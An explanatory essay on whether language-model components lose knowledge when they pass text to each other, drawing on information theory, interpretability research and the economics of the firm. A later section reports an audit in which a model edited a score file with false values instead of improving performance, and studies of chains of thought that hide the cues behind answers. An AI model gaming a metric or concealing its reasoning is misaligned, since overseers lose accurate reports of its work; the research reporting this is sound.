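# What is lost when language models pass information to each other as text

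## Components, messages and the claim that text loses knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts how it continues. Many AI systems now combine several such models, or several separate calls to one model, to work on a task. For example, one call drafts a plan, another criticises it, and a third writes the code, with ordinary text passed between them. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of ways to do without the text, treats this as the standard design. People can read the messages and see what the system did, but the system may be less accurate if a written message contains only part of what the sending model has computed. The size of any such loss affects whether developers should build from many narrow parts or around one broad model.

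A *component* is one language model, or one separate call to it, with its own text and its own task inside a larger system. A *boundary* is the point where one component's output becomes another's input. A *compound AI system* has several interacting parts (model calls, search tools, ordinary code) that produce the result together. In a *pipeline*, the parts work in a fixed order, each on the output of the one before. In a *debate*, several components answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. A *multi-agent system* is any set of components that work on a task and exchange messages. A *single-agent system* is one model that does the whole task by itself.

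### How a message gets from one model to another

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. What it does with them depends on its weights and its context. The *weights* are numbers, often billions of them, set by training. They hold what the model has learned and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The *context* is the text available to the model on one occasion: the instructions, the question, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far.

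The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each token of incoming text. These vectors, called embeddings, pass through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token's vector into a new one, called a hidden state, drawing on the earlier tokens. To do this, the layer computes two more vectors per token, a key and a value. It uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to each later token, and passes the value on in proportion to that relevance. The model stores the keys and values from every layer in the *key-value cache*, because it reuses them for every later token. The hidden states and the cache together make up the model's *internal state*.

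To write, the model turns the top layer's hidden state for the last token into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software draws one entry according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Reading is faster than writing because the model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel.

A message to another component consists only of these tokens. The receiver looks up its own embeddings for them, runs them through its own layers and builds its own cache. Liu describes three steps, in which the sender decodes, the tokens are transported and the receiver re-encodes them, and estimates that together they take about twice as much computation as writing the message alone.

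Text leaves out some of the information the sending model had. If the model gave one word a probability of 55% and another 40%, the text shows only the word that was sampled. The message may also cover only a small part of the sender's context, whereas the sender's cache covers all of it.

But the internal state depends only on the weights and the tokens, so a second copy of the same model that receives the sender's entire context, word for word, will rebuild the same cache, apart from rounding error. It will also compute the same probabilities, including that of the rival word. The only drawback of text in that case is that the copy has to reread the context. Information is lost only when the message is shorter than the context or the receiver has different weights.

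### The claim

Codifying knowledge means putting it into an explicit form that another party can read, which here is text. The claim under test is that a message codifies only part of what the sender has computed, so an integrated model keeps an advantage over a system that divides the same task or skills among components.

In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) write *f* for the step from a model's internal states to sentences. This step is many-to-one, meaning different states can produce the same sentence. Suppose component A is in state *h* and sends the message *f(h)*. Component B can only estimate *h* from the message, and the estimate will almost never be exact. They argue that these errors accumulate over several rounds until the components' behaviour diverges.

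This argument is theoretical, and it is weaker than it seems. It does not hold for an identical copy that gets the full context, for the reason just given. More importantly, B seldom needs A's exact state. That state includes many details that are useful only to A, such as the phrasings it did not choose, and two states that differ only in such details can produce the same sentence without harm. Harm occurs when *f* maps two states that call for different actions by B to the same message. How often this happens with ordinary messages is an empirical question. There is also an information-theoretic proof in favour of the single model, but it rests on its own assumptions.

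Text may leave out most of a model's internal state, and the divided system may still do as well as an undivided one if what is left out is irrelevant to the task.

### Know-how inside the firm

The idea is older than language models. Economists have long asked why firms exist when people could buy everything they need from one another under contract. A common answer was that firms curb the self-interested behaviour that contracts leave room for. Kogut and Zander (1992), in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, argued instead that firms exist because they are better than markets at sharing and transferring what their members know. They divided that knowledge into information, such as who knows what, and know-how, such as how to organise a research team.

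In *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation*, a reprint of a 1993 article, Kogut and Zander (2003) use a stockroom to illustrate the difference between information and know-how. The fact that it holds 100 items is information, and the practice of reordering when 25 are left is know-how. The example is imperfect because that rule is easy to write down, while their theory mainly concerns know-how that a company has to send engineers to a new plant to pass on. They tested the idea using questionnaires on 82 cases in which companies had transferred the capability to manufacture one of 35 major Swedish innovations to another country, and they built scales for how easy each technology was to codify and to teach. The harder a technology was to codify and to teach, the more likely the company was to transfer it to a wholly owned subsidiary rather than license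 it to an outsider.

That indirectly supports the view that know-how moves more cheaply inside a firm. It shows which route companies chose, but not how much know-how was lost on the other. Kogut and Zander also report an earlier estimate by the economist David Teece, who found that in 27 projects, transfer made up between 2% and 59% of the total cost, and that the cost of transfer fell with each repetition. A range that wide suggests that the kind of knowledge and the recipient's experience matter more than whether the knowledge crosses a firm's boundary.

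*Knowledge-Based Approaches to the Theory of the Firm*, a critique in the same journal as the 1992 article, argued that explaining why firms exist requires opportunism or something like it. It accepted that theories of knowledge may help explain where a firm's boundaries lie. Only the point about boundaries matters for language models, so the objection doesn't undermine the analogy.

The analogy with the firm is looser than it looks. Grant (1996), in *Toward a knowledge-based theory of the firm*, located knowledge in individual specialists and argued that the firm's role is to integrate it. A firm is therefore already a divided system, whose members communicate by talking and writing memos. It differs from a market because its members share codes and habits. The closest counterpart in AI may be several copies of one model, which share all their habits, while models from different developers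 would correspond to a market. One model with all the skills in a single set of weights is more integrated than any firm.

### AI as a set of services

In AI, the question of boundaries between components arose in a debate about safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. It could be a growing collection of services, including one that develops new services, which together would cover any task. Rohin Shah's summary of the report, published under the same title, describes each service as having a bounded task, resources and time to finish. Services communicate over clearly defined channels, so people can inspect what passes between them even if each service is opaque inside. If developers are to build AI this way, the drawbacks of each boundary between services are also drawbacks of the whole approach.

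Drexler expected the loss to be small, because different kinds of work draw on largely separate knowledge. He wrote that merging the daily tasks of organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations would bring little benefit, and that whoever coordinates them, to run a chemical plant for example, needs only a limited part of what each specialist knows. His machine-learning example was a translation model in which one part of the network sends fragments of sentences to a few of its thousands of "experts". These small networks all started out alike and specialised during training without instruction. The example supports his point about specialisation, but the experts formed a single system, learned together and exchanged vectors. His sketch of how a system might match tasks to services also relied on vectors, which the services would learn jointly, so his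 proposal does not depend on components communicating in text.

Shah disagreed about performance, expecting a single integrated agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one. He noted that in computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task end to end had beaten systems with a hand-designed structure. Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on CAIS* (short for Drexler's "comprehensive AI services") that the less powerful each service is, the harder it becomes to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent. His example was the essay he was writing, which drew on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how a service that held such an impression would pass it to a service that wrote essays.

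Nobody in this exchange had measured the loss, and they were picturing services that developers would train separately. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that developers instead train one foundation model on broad data at great expense and then adapt it cheaply to particular tasks. Two "services" in a present-day system may therefore be the same weights with different prompts, and the boundary between them differs from the one Drexler and his critics had in mind.

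### What exactly a system splits

Several copies of one model can split a job, with one searching, one drafting and one checking. Because the copies have the same skills, their messages only need to carry results and intermediate steps, and a copy that received the full record could reconstruct the rest. If accuracy drops, the likely cause is a poor summary or a badly allocated budget, not know-how that is hard to put into words, since the receiver already has it.

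A system can also split information between components, which may well have identical weights. For example, one component holds the customer's records and another the price list, and neither can see the other's documents. They need to exchange only facts, which are the easiest kind of knowledge to write down. But one component may still leave out a fact whose importance only the other could recognise, and the other may fail to ask for it.

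A system can also split capabilities among models with different weights. Suppose one model is strong in medicine, another is strong in programming, and they have to build a drug dose calculator. The medical model can write a specification with formulas and limits, but it can't include everything it would use to notice, halfway through the code, that an intermediate value makes no sense for a child. A model with both skills could notice this while writing the code. Here the message has to substitute for know-how that the receiver lacks, which is the situation the theory of the firm describes.

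Only experiments that split capabilities between models test the claim directly. The ideal experiment would compare two specialists that exchange text with one model that has both sets of skills, at the same budget. This is hard to arrange because it requires an integrated model, and models with different weights tend to differ in more than the skill of interest. Experiments with copies of one model are much easier to run. A loss in one of them shows that communicating through text can hurt performance, but leaves open whether skills suffer when they are divided between models. Many practical systems split two or three things at once, so a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to a single cause.

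### What "equal compute" counts

A system with several components usually does more computing than a single call, and more computing can raise accuracy on its own. A fair comparison therefore gives the system and the single model the same computing budget. The single model usually uses its budget for *self-consistency*, which means sampling several independent answers and taking the most common one. However, whether the two budgets are equal depends on the unit used to measure them.

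If three agents debate a 200-token question over three rounds, and each answer is 300 tokens long, they generate nine answers, or 2,700 tokens. In the first round, each agent reads only the question, for a total of 600 tokens. In the second and third rounds, each agent reads the question and the three answers from the previous round, which makes 1,100 tokens per agent and 3,300 per round. The agents read 7,200 tokens altogether. Generating nine independent samples also produces 2,700 tokens, but requires reading only the question nine times, or 1,800 tokens.

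| What the budget counts | Debate | Nine samples | Samples that the debate's budget would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Generated tokens | 2,700 | 2,700 | 9 |
| All tokens, read and generated | 9,900 | 4,500 | just under 20 |
| Money, if a generated token costs five times a read one | 20,700 units | 15,300 units | about 12 |

A study would thus compare the debate with a vote among nine samples if it counted only generated tokens, or nineteen if it counted all tokens. The larger vote is harder to beat wherever extra samples help, so the debate could win one comparison and lose the other with the same answers. The gap widens if agents keep the whole history in view. With all six earlier answers in the third-round prompts, the number of tokens read rises to 9,900 and the budget would cover 25 samples. The gap narrows if the software stores and reuses the cache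 for shared text, though this also reduces computation for the nine samples, which all start from the same question.

Many recent models write a long stretch of reasoning before the answer, and other components usually see only the answer. Some studies set the budget in these *thinking tokens* alone. If each of the nine calls uses 2,000 of them, each system generates 20,700 tokens, the debate still reads 7,200, and its total would cover 11 samples rather than nearly 20. The choice of unit therefore matters most when models answer briefly and pass on everything they write.

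## What a model's text leaves out of its internal state

A token budget limits how much the components can write, but how much of the sender's computation those tokens convey depends first on how the model turns its vectors into words.

### From 4,096 numbers to one token

A model with roughly the dimensions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 entries. To predict the next token, it multiplies the top layer's hidden state for the last token by a fixed set of weights, the unembedding matrix, which gives one score per entry. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

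Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, about 3,860 times as much. Advocates of replacing text often start from a comparison like this. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 15 bits per token and about 40,000 per hidden state.

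Seventeen bits is also a maximum, which a token reaches only if all 128,000 entries are equally likely. Suppose the model gives one word 55%, another 40% and a third the remaining 5%. A reader who already knew those probabilities would learn only about 1.2 bits on average from seeing which word the software drew.

But the 65,536 bits measure storage, which can far exceed information content. A photograph of a handwritten "yes" may fill two megabytes but conveys only one bit as the answer to a yes-or-no question. If a model has read only ten tokens, 170 bits are enough to identify them, and the hidden state can be computed from those tokens and the weights. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* analyzed four agents that exchanged hidden states on mathematics, science and coding problems, and found that most of the space in those states was effectively unused. A simple classifier could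 easily identify the agents' task and each agent's role from the states, but a receiver's own instructions would normally include both.

The list of 4,096 numbers is the result of a calculation that the receiver may be able to repeat. The ratio of 3,860 to one would matter if the receiver had to reproduce an arbitrary list of that length.

### When text is enough to rebuild the state

In a standard transformer, an identical copy that rereads the sender's complete token sequence rebuilds the same internal state. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because it affects the state only through the tokens it selects, which are already in the sequence. Small rounding differences between machines can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, but they don't remove any knowledge.

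To be complete, the sequence has to include the sender's instructions, its thinking tokens and the results of any tools it used, and it has to start in the same place. If a developer puts "You are the reviewer" before the record, every later vector changes, because each one depends on all the tokens before it. The reviewer still has all the information, but its internal state differs from the sender's. The developer can avoid this by putting the new instruction after the record.

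Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse question, whether the state preserves all of the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they proved that two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state at the last token. They treated the distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a kind of smoothness which implies that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. For any two different prompts, they could construct weights that make the distance positive, which rules out the first case. Randomly initialized weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and they showed that gradient descent does not move the weights into it.

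They then looked for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that gave the same state in any model they tested. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states by trying candidate tokens at each position until the computed state matches the observed one. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, in 28 seconds on average.

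The algorithm needs the states at all positions. In principle the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues had no efficient way to recover the prompt from that state. The proof also assumes numbers of unlimited precision. With 16 bits per number, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible states of the model described above, so some of these prompts must share a last state, although nearly all prompts of that length would be gibberish. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are invertible only if the inputs are restricted to real ones, so they are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense.

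For a message between components, the more useful direction is from text to state, and it fails in four situations.

The sender may shorten the text. If it reads a 30,000-token log and passes on a 300-token note, even a perfect copy of the sender can't reconstruct the rest of the log from the note. Sending only the answer, without the thinking tokens, has the same effect on a smaller scale.

The sender may also have received input that the system doesn't pass on, such as a photograph, a recording or a customer's file. If the sender describes an X-ray in text, the receiver can't check the image for details the description left out.

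A model may reason in vectors that never become tokens. Du and colleagues trained a sender model to use its last hidden state as its next input, whereas an ordinary model uses the token it has just written. These steps produce no text from which a copy of the model could reconstruct them, so the researchers sent the vectors themselves.

Finally, the receiver may have different weights, so it can read every word the sender read and still compute different vectors. For example, the sender's training may have enabled it to recognise a rare disease from a list of symptoms. The record contains the symptoms, but it contains the diagnosis only if the sender wrote it down. Only this loss involves a skill that the receiver lacks. A system of identical copies can avoid the first two losses by passing on more of what the sender saw, if it can process the extra text.

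### What survives a trip through text

In *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, Wenzel (2026) set out to show that models represent complex concepts in ways that text can't fully express. Wenzel used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a language. Wenzel compared full hidden states, these features and ordinary text as ways of passing on a concept. The comparison used a probe, a small classifier trained to tell the concepts apart. The probe was 80.4% accurate on text and 99.4% accurate on the features, even though the features took up 28 times less space than the full hidden states.

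Wenzel also tracked individual features as the model's state was converted to text and back into a state. After this round trip, 88% of the original features had disappeared and a different set had replaced them, so the original features had not just weakened.

Both results seemed to support the hypothesis, but performance on cross-lingual concept tasks did not. The latent channel did as well as text but never better, and adding latent features to the text didn't help. Wenzel concluded that the features lost in text mostly or entirely encode surface form, such as wording, and have little to do with the meaning the tasks required.

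That conclusion is plausible, but a tie doesn't establish it, because the two channels would also tie if the tasks were easy enough for text to suffice. Wenzel calls for deeper tasks with more complex concepts. The probe's 19-point advantage shows that the features made the concepts easier to tell apart, but a classifier can rely on patterns in the vectors that the receiving model would never use.

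One way to check the explanation is to reword a text without changing its meaning and count how many features change. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) did this with Google's Gemma-3-27B, using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. The overlap averaged 0.73 when a Serbian sentence changed from Latin to Cyrillic script, 0.63 after a paraphrase and 0.50 after a change of language. If both versions activate equally many features, an overlap of 0.63 means that about 77% of the features active in the original stay active after a paraphrase.

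So nearly a quarter of the features can change while the meaning stays the same, which partly supports Wenzel. But paraphrasing seems to account for far less than Wenzel's 88%. The two experiments used different measures, so we can't tell from the gap between their results how much meaning was lost. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* also concludes that features mostly encode abstract meaning, which fits poorly with the view that the features lost in a round trip are mostly about form.

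A message is easier to judge when its content is either right or wrong. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), one model writes out a tree-structured expression as text, and another tries to rebuild the expression from that text. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, correctly rebuilt only 28.6% of 830 five-level expressions from its own text. It rebuilt 78.0% when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the text. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B rebuilt only 16.1% from Gemini's text.

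Two instances of the same model lost most of the expressions, although they had the same weights, because the reader had only the text and not the writer's context. A better writer nearly tripled the score, so most of the loss came from how Qwen3-14B wrote the text rather than from a limit on what text can express. A message from a different model can therefore be better than one from a copy, if the other model is better at putting the content into words.

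### The part of the state that can become words

If most of a hidden state is irrelevant to the next component, it matters whether the model can put the relevant part into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer and each word in the vocabulary, they looked for the direction in the hidden state that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later.

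Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a hidden state at layer ℓ affects the top layer's states at the same position and all later ones. Averaged over 1,000 prompts, these effects form a matrix:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(top) / ∂*h*(ℓ)

Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix and then by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every word. Researchers can read the highest-scoring words as what the model is disposed to talk about, even if it never does. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the state that a small number of these word directions can express. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's hidden states.

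The J-space had a disproportionately large effect on the model's answers. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split their vector for each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. When they replaced the J-space part with that of another item, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

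The same pattern appeared in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model needs the intermediate concept "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken step changed the answer accordingly in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest of that step changed it in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that when the researchers removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

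These results help explain how a message can leave out most of a model's internal state and still convey what the recipient needs. The model could name most of the steps its reasoning depends on, and much of the rest of the state supports fluent writing and other routine work, which a copy of the model can do itself.

A receiver with different skills may need some of that routine work. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue them. It broke its lines at about the right place, although no number appeared in the J-space, and changing the numbers there did not affect where it broke them. When they asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. A model can thus use a quantity without having it ready in words, and a receiver that knows what to ask may be able to get it. This resembles know-how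 in Kogut and Zander's sense, except that the answer gives the receiver one result and not the ability to produce the next one.

The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its authors describe it as approximate and incomplete. Swaps worked poorly for small numbers, perhaps because the model handles them elsewhere or represents them in directions that the lens misses. The main experiments used the developer's own models, although *J-Space*, an outside walkthrough from Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

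### Reasoning that omits what led to the answer

A model may also leave out something it could have said. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, the word "manipulation" was active in its J-space but did not appear in its output.

Researchers found such omissions earlier by comparing what models wrote with what changed their answers. Many models write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The chain is *faithful* if those steps reflect the process that produced the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two experiments from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that models wrote plausible justifications for answers they had taken from superficial cues in the prompt. Lanham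 and colleagues cut chains short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the correct answer.

Those models predate the ones trained specifically to reason at length. Anthropic studied the same question for these newer models in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, and later work has found that the omissions can be selective. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern is general, readers of a chain of thought will seldom learn about a cue that helped the model.

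Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and defends each answer with a different argument. For example, it might agree that one river is longer than another and also that it is shorter. Models that think at length before answering were more faithful than the others, but not entirely faithful.

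Even when a chain of thought is unfaithful, a copy that receives the whole prompt can rebuild the state, because the hint is in the prompt and the copy will compute its effect too. But a component that sees only the reasoning can be misled. Suppose one component finds a note in a file that gives the answer as C, then writes a derivation of C without mentioning the note. A second component may mistake the derivation for independent evidence and repeat the error if the note was wrong. The experiments on faithfulness measured how often models leave out such a cue, not how often the omission makes the next component fail. If C is correct, the second component may lose no accuracy, though a person who reads the messages will still get the wrong idea of where the answer came from.

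## The theoretical argument for a single model

Two papers from spring 2026 offer general proofs that compare a single model with a divided system. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) proves that a reader of the full context can do at least as well as a reader of messages derived from it. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves the same for whole networks of components and derives a formula for the loss the messages cause. Both proofs are sound, but real systems often violate their assumptions.

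### Information about an answer

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a question has four equally likely answers, a reader starts with two bits of uncertainty, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right answer. A document that rules out two of the four leaves one bit of uncertainty, so it provides one bit of information about the answer.

*Mutual information*, written I(Y;C), is the average amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if C and Y are unrelated, and it equals all of the initial uncertainty about Y if C determines Y.

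### Why a reader of the full context can do at least as well

Tran and Kiela write Y for the correct answer and C for the full context available to the single model, including its earlier reasoning. M stands for the messages that components pass to one another. They assume that M = g(C), meaning that the components compute their messages from C, possibly with some randomness. For a reader who already knows C, M then contains no further clue to Y. A standard theorem, the *data processing inequality*, gives

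I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

In other words, no amount of processing can make C more informative about the answer than it already was.

The second half of the proof compares error rates, since information measured in bits is not the same as accuracy. Suppose we have the best possible rule for answering from M. A reader of C can generate a message from C exactly as the components would, then apply the rule to that message. This reader will be wrong exactly as often as the reader of M. The lowest achievable error from C is therefore no higher than the lowest from M, and it may be lower if a better rule uses more of C.

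The proof allows a system of several models to tie with a single model. If the question asks for the total of an invoice and the message states the total, the receiver doesn't need to see the invoice. For ideal readers, there is also a tie whenever the last component sees the whole context along with the messages, as in many debates, because the messages neither add information to C nor remove any. A loss is possible only if the component that answers lacks some part of C that bears on the answer.

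### What a message costs

Ao and colleagues model a system as a network in which messages travel only forward. Some evidence, such as the prompt, reaches every component, and some, such as the result of a database query, may reach only one. They compare the network with a central decision maker that sees all the evidence and makes the best possible use of it. For any penalties on wrong decisions, the network's expected penalty is at least as high as the central decision maker's.

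If all components work from the same evidence, the best network does exactly as well as one encoder that compresses the evidence into a message the same size as the network's final message, and one reader that answers from it. If the components are ideal, adding planners, critics or reviewers in between does not improve the answer.

To put a number on the loss, Ao and colleagues let the reader report probabilities and score them by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, giving the correct answer 50% costs one bit, and giving it 25% costs two. If H is all the evidence and M is the message that replaces it, the expected cost of the replacement is

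I(Y;H|M)

This is the information about the answer that someone who has the message could still gain from the evidence. Suppose a laboratory report always makes one of two diagnoses 90% likely, but in a quarter of cases a summary of it gives the other diagnosis as the more likely one. A reader of the summary can be only 70% sure of the diagnosis it gives. The average uncertainty is 0.47 bits with the report and 0.88 bits with the summary, so the summary loses 0.41 bits.

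The losses along a chain of messages add up, and none can be negative. A handoff loses nothing if an ideal reader would assign the same probabilities after it as before it. A long chain can therefore lose less than a short one, so the number of components or rounds is a poor estimate of the loss.

Ao and colleagues also tested a relay on 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 90.7% correctly by itself. In the relay, the first component read the question and was told to analyze it in writing without answering. Each later component saw only the message before it. Accuracy was 41.2% with two components, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

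These figures show how much depends on the content of the message, but not what an ordinary pipeline loses, because few developers would hide the question from the component that has to answer it. In a comparison on 50 of the questions, three components that passed on several paragraphs of prose scored 58.1%, while three that passed on a probability for each of the four options scored 75.2%. The probabilities worked better at least partly because they let the first component give its answer.

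### Four assumptions behind the proofs

To conclude from these proofs that a single model will outperform a divided system, one has to assume the following:

1. The single model has room for everything in C.
2. It makes perfect use of C, however long or cluttered C is.
3. No component contributes evidence or knowledge that the single model lacks.
4. Both systems are the best possible readers of what they receive.

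Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that the central decision maker in Ao and colleagues' proof has unlimited capacity, whereas a model can read only as much text at once as fits in its context window. If a company's records don't fit, the single model also has to work from a selection or a summary. The comparison is then between two incomplete versions of C, which the inequality doesn't rank. Two hospitals that are legally barred from pooling their patient files can't build the central reader at all, although it remains useful as a benchmark.

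Even when the text fits, models can overlook facts in a long context. Tran and Kiela address this in a corollary that replaces C with a degraded version C̃, from which some information is missing or hard to recover. They show that the lowest achievable error can only stay the same or rise as the degradation gets worse. The original inequality still guarantees that I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), but not that I(Y;C̃) ≥ I(Y;M). Ten components that each read 30 pages of a contract might report a clause that one model misses when it reads all 300.

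Once Tran and Kiela had masked or randomly replaced 70% of the tokens, a pipeline outperformed the single model. But both systems read the corrupted text, so the pipeline computed its messages from C̃ rather than from an intact C. An ideal reader of C̃ would have done at least as well as the pipeline, so the result shows that the single model was not an ideal reader. This is a different failure from the one in the corollary.

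### New evidence and different skills

A component that runs a search or queries a database may retrieve something that C doesn't contain. M is then no longer a function of C, so the proof doesn't apply. Ao and colleagues illustrated this with questions about 200 fictional entities. GPT-4.1 mini scored 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one. The test used only one component, so the gain came from the evidence and not from dividing the work. A fair comparison has to give the single model the same tools.

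Conversely, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that if the components' private material, taken as a whole, adds nothing about the answer beyond what they all share, exchanging messages won't add anything either. The material has to be taken as a whole because pieces that are uninformative separately can be informative together. Suppose three components each see one random bit, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number of the bits are 1. Any two of the bits leave the answer at 50:50, but all three determine it.

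*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the data processing inequality to successive rounds of debate among identical agents. If each round works only from the previous round's outputs, the amount of information the outputs contain about the original evidence cannot increase from one round to the next. Agents that consult the evidence again can recover information that earlier rounds lost.

Differences in skill are harder to fit into the proofs, which have no separate variable for a model's weights. Ao and colleagues count a shared base model as part of the common evidence, which suits a system of identical copies. But suppose a medical model can recognise a rare disease from a list of symptoms and a programming model can't. We could assume that the ideal reader of C knows how symptoms relate to diseases. That reader already has the medical skill, so the proof assumes the integrated model whose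 advantage is in question. We could instead count the medical model's training as evidence that the programming model lacks. The medical model's message then adds information, and the programming model alone may do worse than the pair.

Either way, the theorem favours only a single model that has both skills and uses them perfectly. It doesn't show whether developers can train both skills into one set of weights without weakening either. This gap is more serious for the question of splitting capabilities than the limits on context are.

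### Information that a reader can use

Ao and colleagues count the result of running a program's tests as new evidence. But if the program is deterministic, its code and inputs already determine the result, so it adds no information for an ideal reader who has them and unlimited time to work it out. The result can still be very helpful to a real model. Mutual information doesn't measure this benefit because it doesn't account for how long the result would take to compute.

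Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a particular kind of reader. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply, for instance every rule that finishes within an hour. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is the improvement that the best of those rules can make by looking at X:

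I_V(X → Y) = (lowest expected log loss without X) − (lowest expected log loss with X)

If V includes every conceivable rule, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing X can increase the usable information, even though, by the data processing inequality, it cannot increase mutual information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has as much mutual information with whatever the text reveals as the plain text does, but almost none of it is usable until someone decrypts the message.

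Factoring works the same way. 8,051 is the product of the primes 83 and 97 and of no other pair, so anyone who knows the product can in principle work out the factors. Now suppose someone multiplies two random 300-digit primes, shows a model the product N and asks for the last digit of the smaller prime. The digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and these are about equally likely, so the initial uncertainty is about two bits. N determines the digit, so it contains all of that information. A message that states the two primes adds no information for an ideal reader who already has N.

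A reader with an ordinary computer and a few days can't factor such a number by any known method. It can only guess the digit, and will be right about a quarter of the time, so N provides almost no usable information about it. Once the reader receives the message, it can read off the answer and confirm the factors by multiplying them. The usable information rises from nearly zero to two bits, although the mutual information hasn't changed. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws the same distinction between a fixed total of information and the part that a limited procedure can extract.

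The example shows that a message can help even if it contains no new evidence, but it doesn't show that a divided system is better. If the sender found the factors by a long computation, a single model with the same budget and method could have done that computation and kept the result in its context. Dividing the work helps only if it brings some further advantage, such as a sender with a better method or a receiver with less irrelevant text to read.

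How much information is usable also depends on the reader. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, the larger of two Qwen models rebuilt far more expressions from Gemini's text than the smaller one did. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about a model's vectors, which may contain a lot of information about an answer in a form that a given reader can't extract. So a sentence may be more useful to the receiver than an internal state that contains more information.

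Xu and colleagues' definition requires that a reader can always ignore X, which real models can't always do. This requirement ensures that usable information is never negative. Tran and Kiela's proof relies on the same ability, because the reader of C must produce a message and then ignore everything else. A real model can write that message to itself, but the rest of C stays in its context and may distract it. When Tran and Kiela added irrelevant sentences to the context, accuracy fell, whereas an ideal reader's accuracy would not.

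### A limit that doesn't depend on the budget

Tran and Kiela frame their argument in terms of equal budgets of thinking tokens, but the number of tokens doesn't appear in the proof. For a real model the budget matters, and exchanging messages is only one way to use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore concludes that the information argument doesn't establish whether debate or self-consistency performs better at equal tokens, and leaves that question to experiments.

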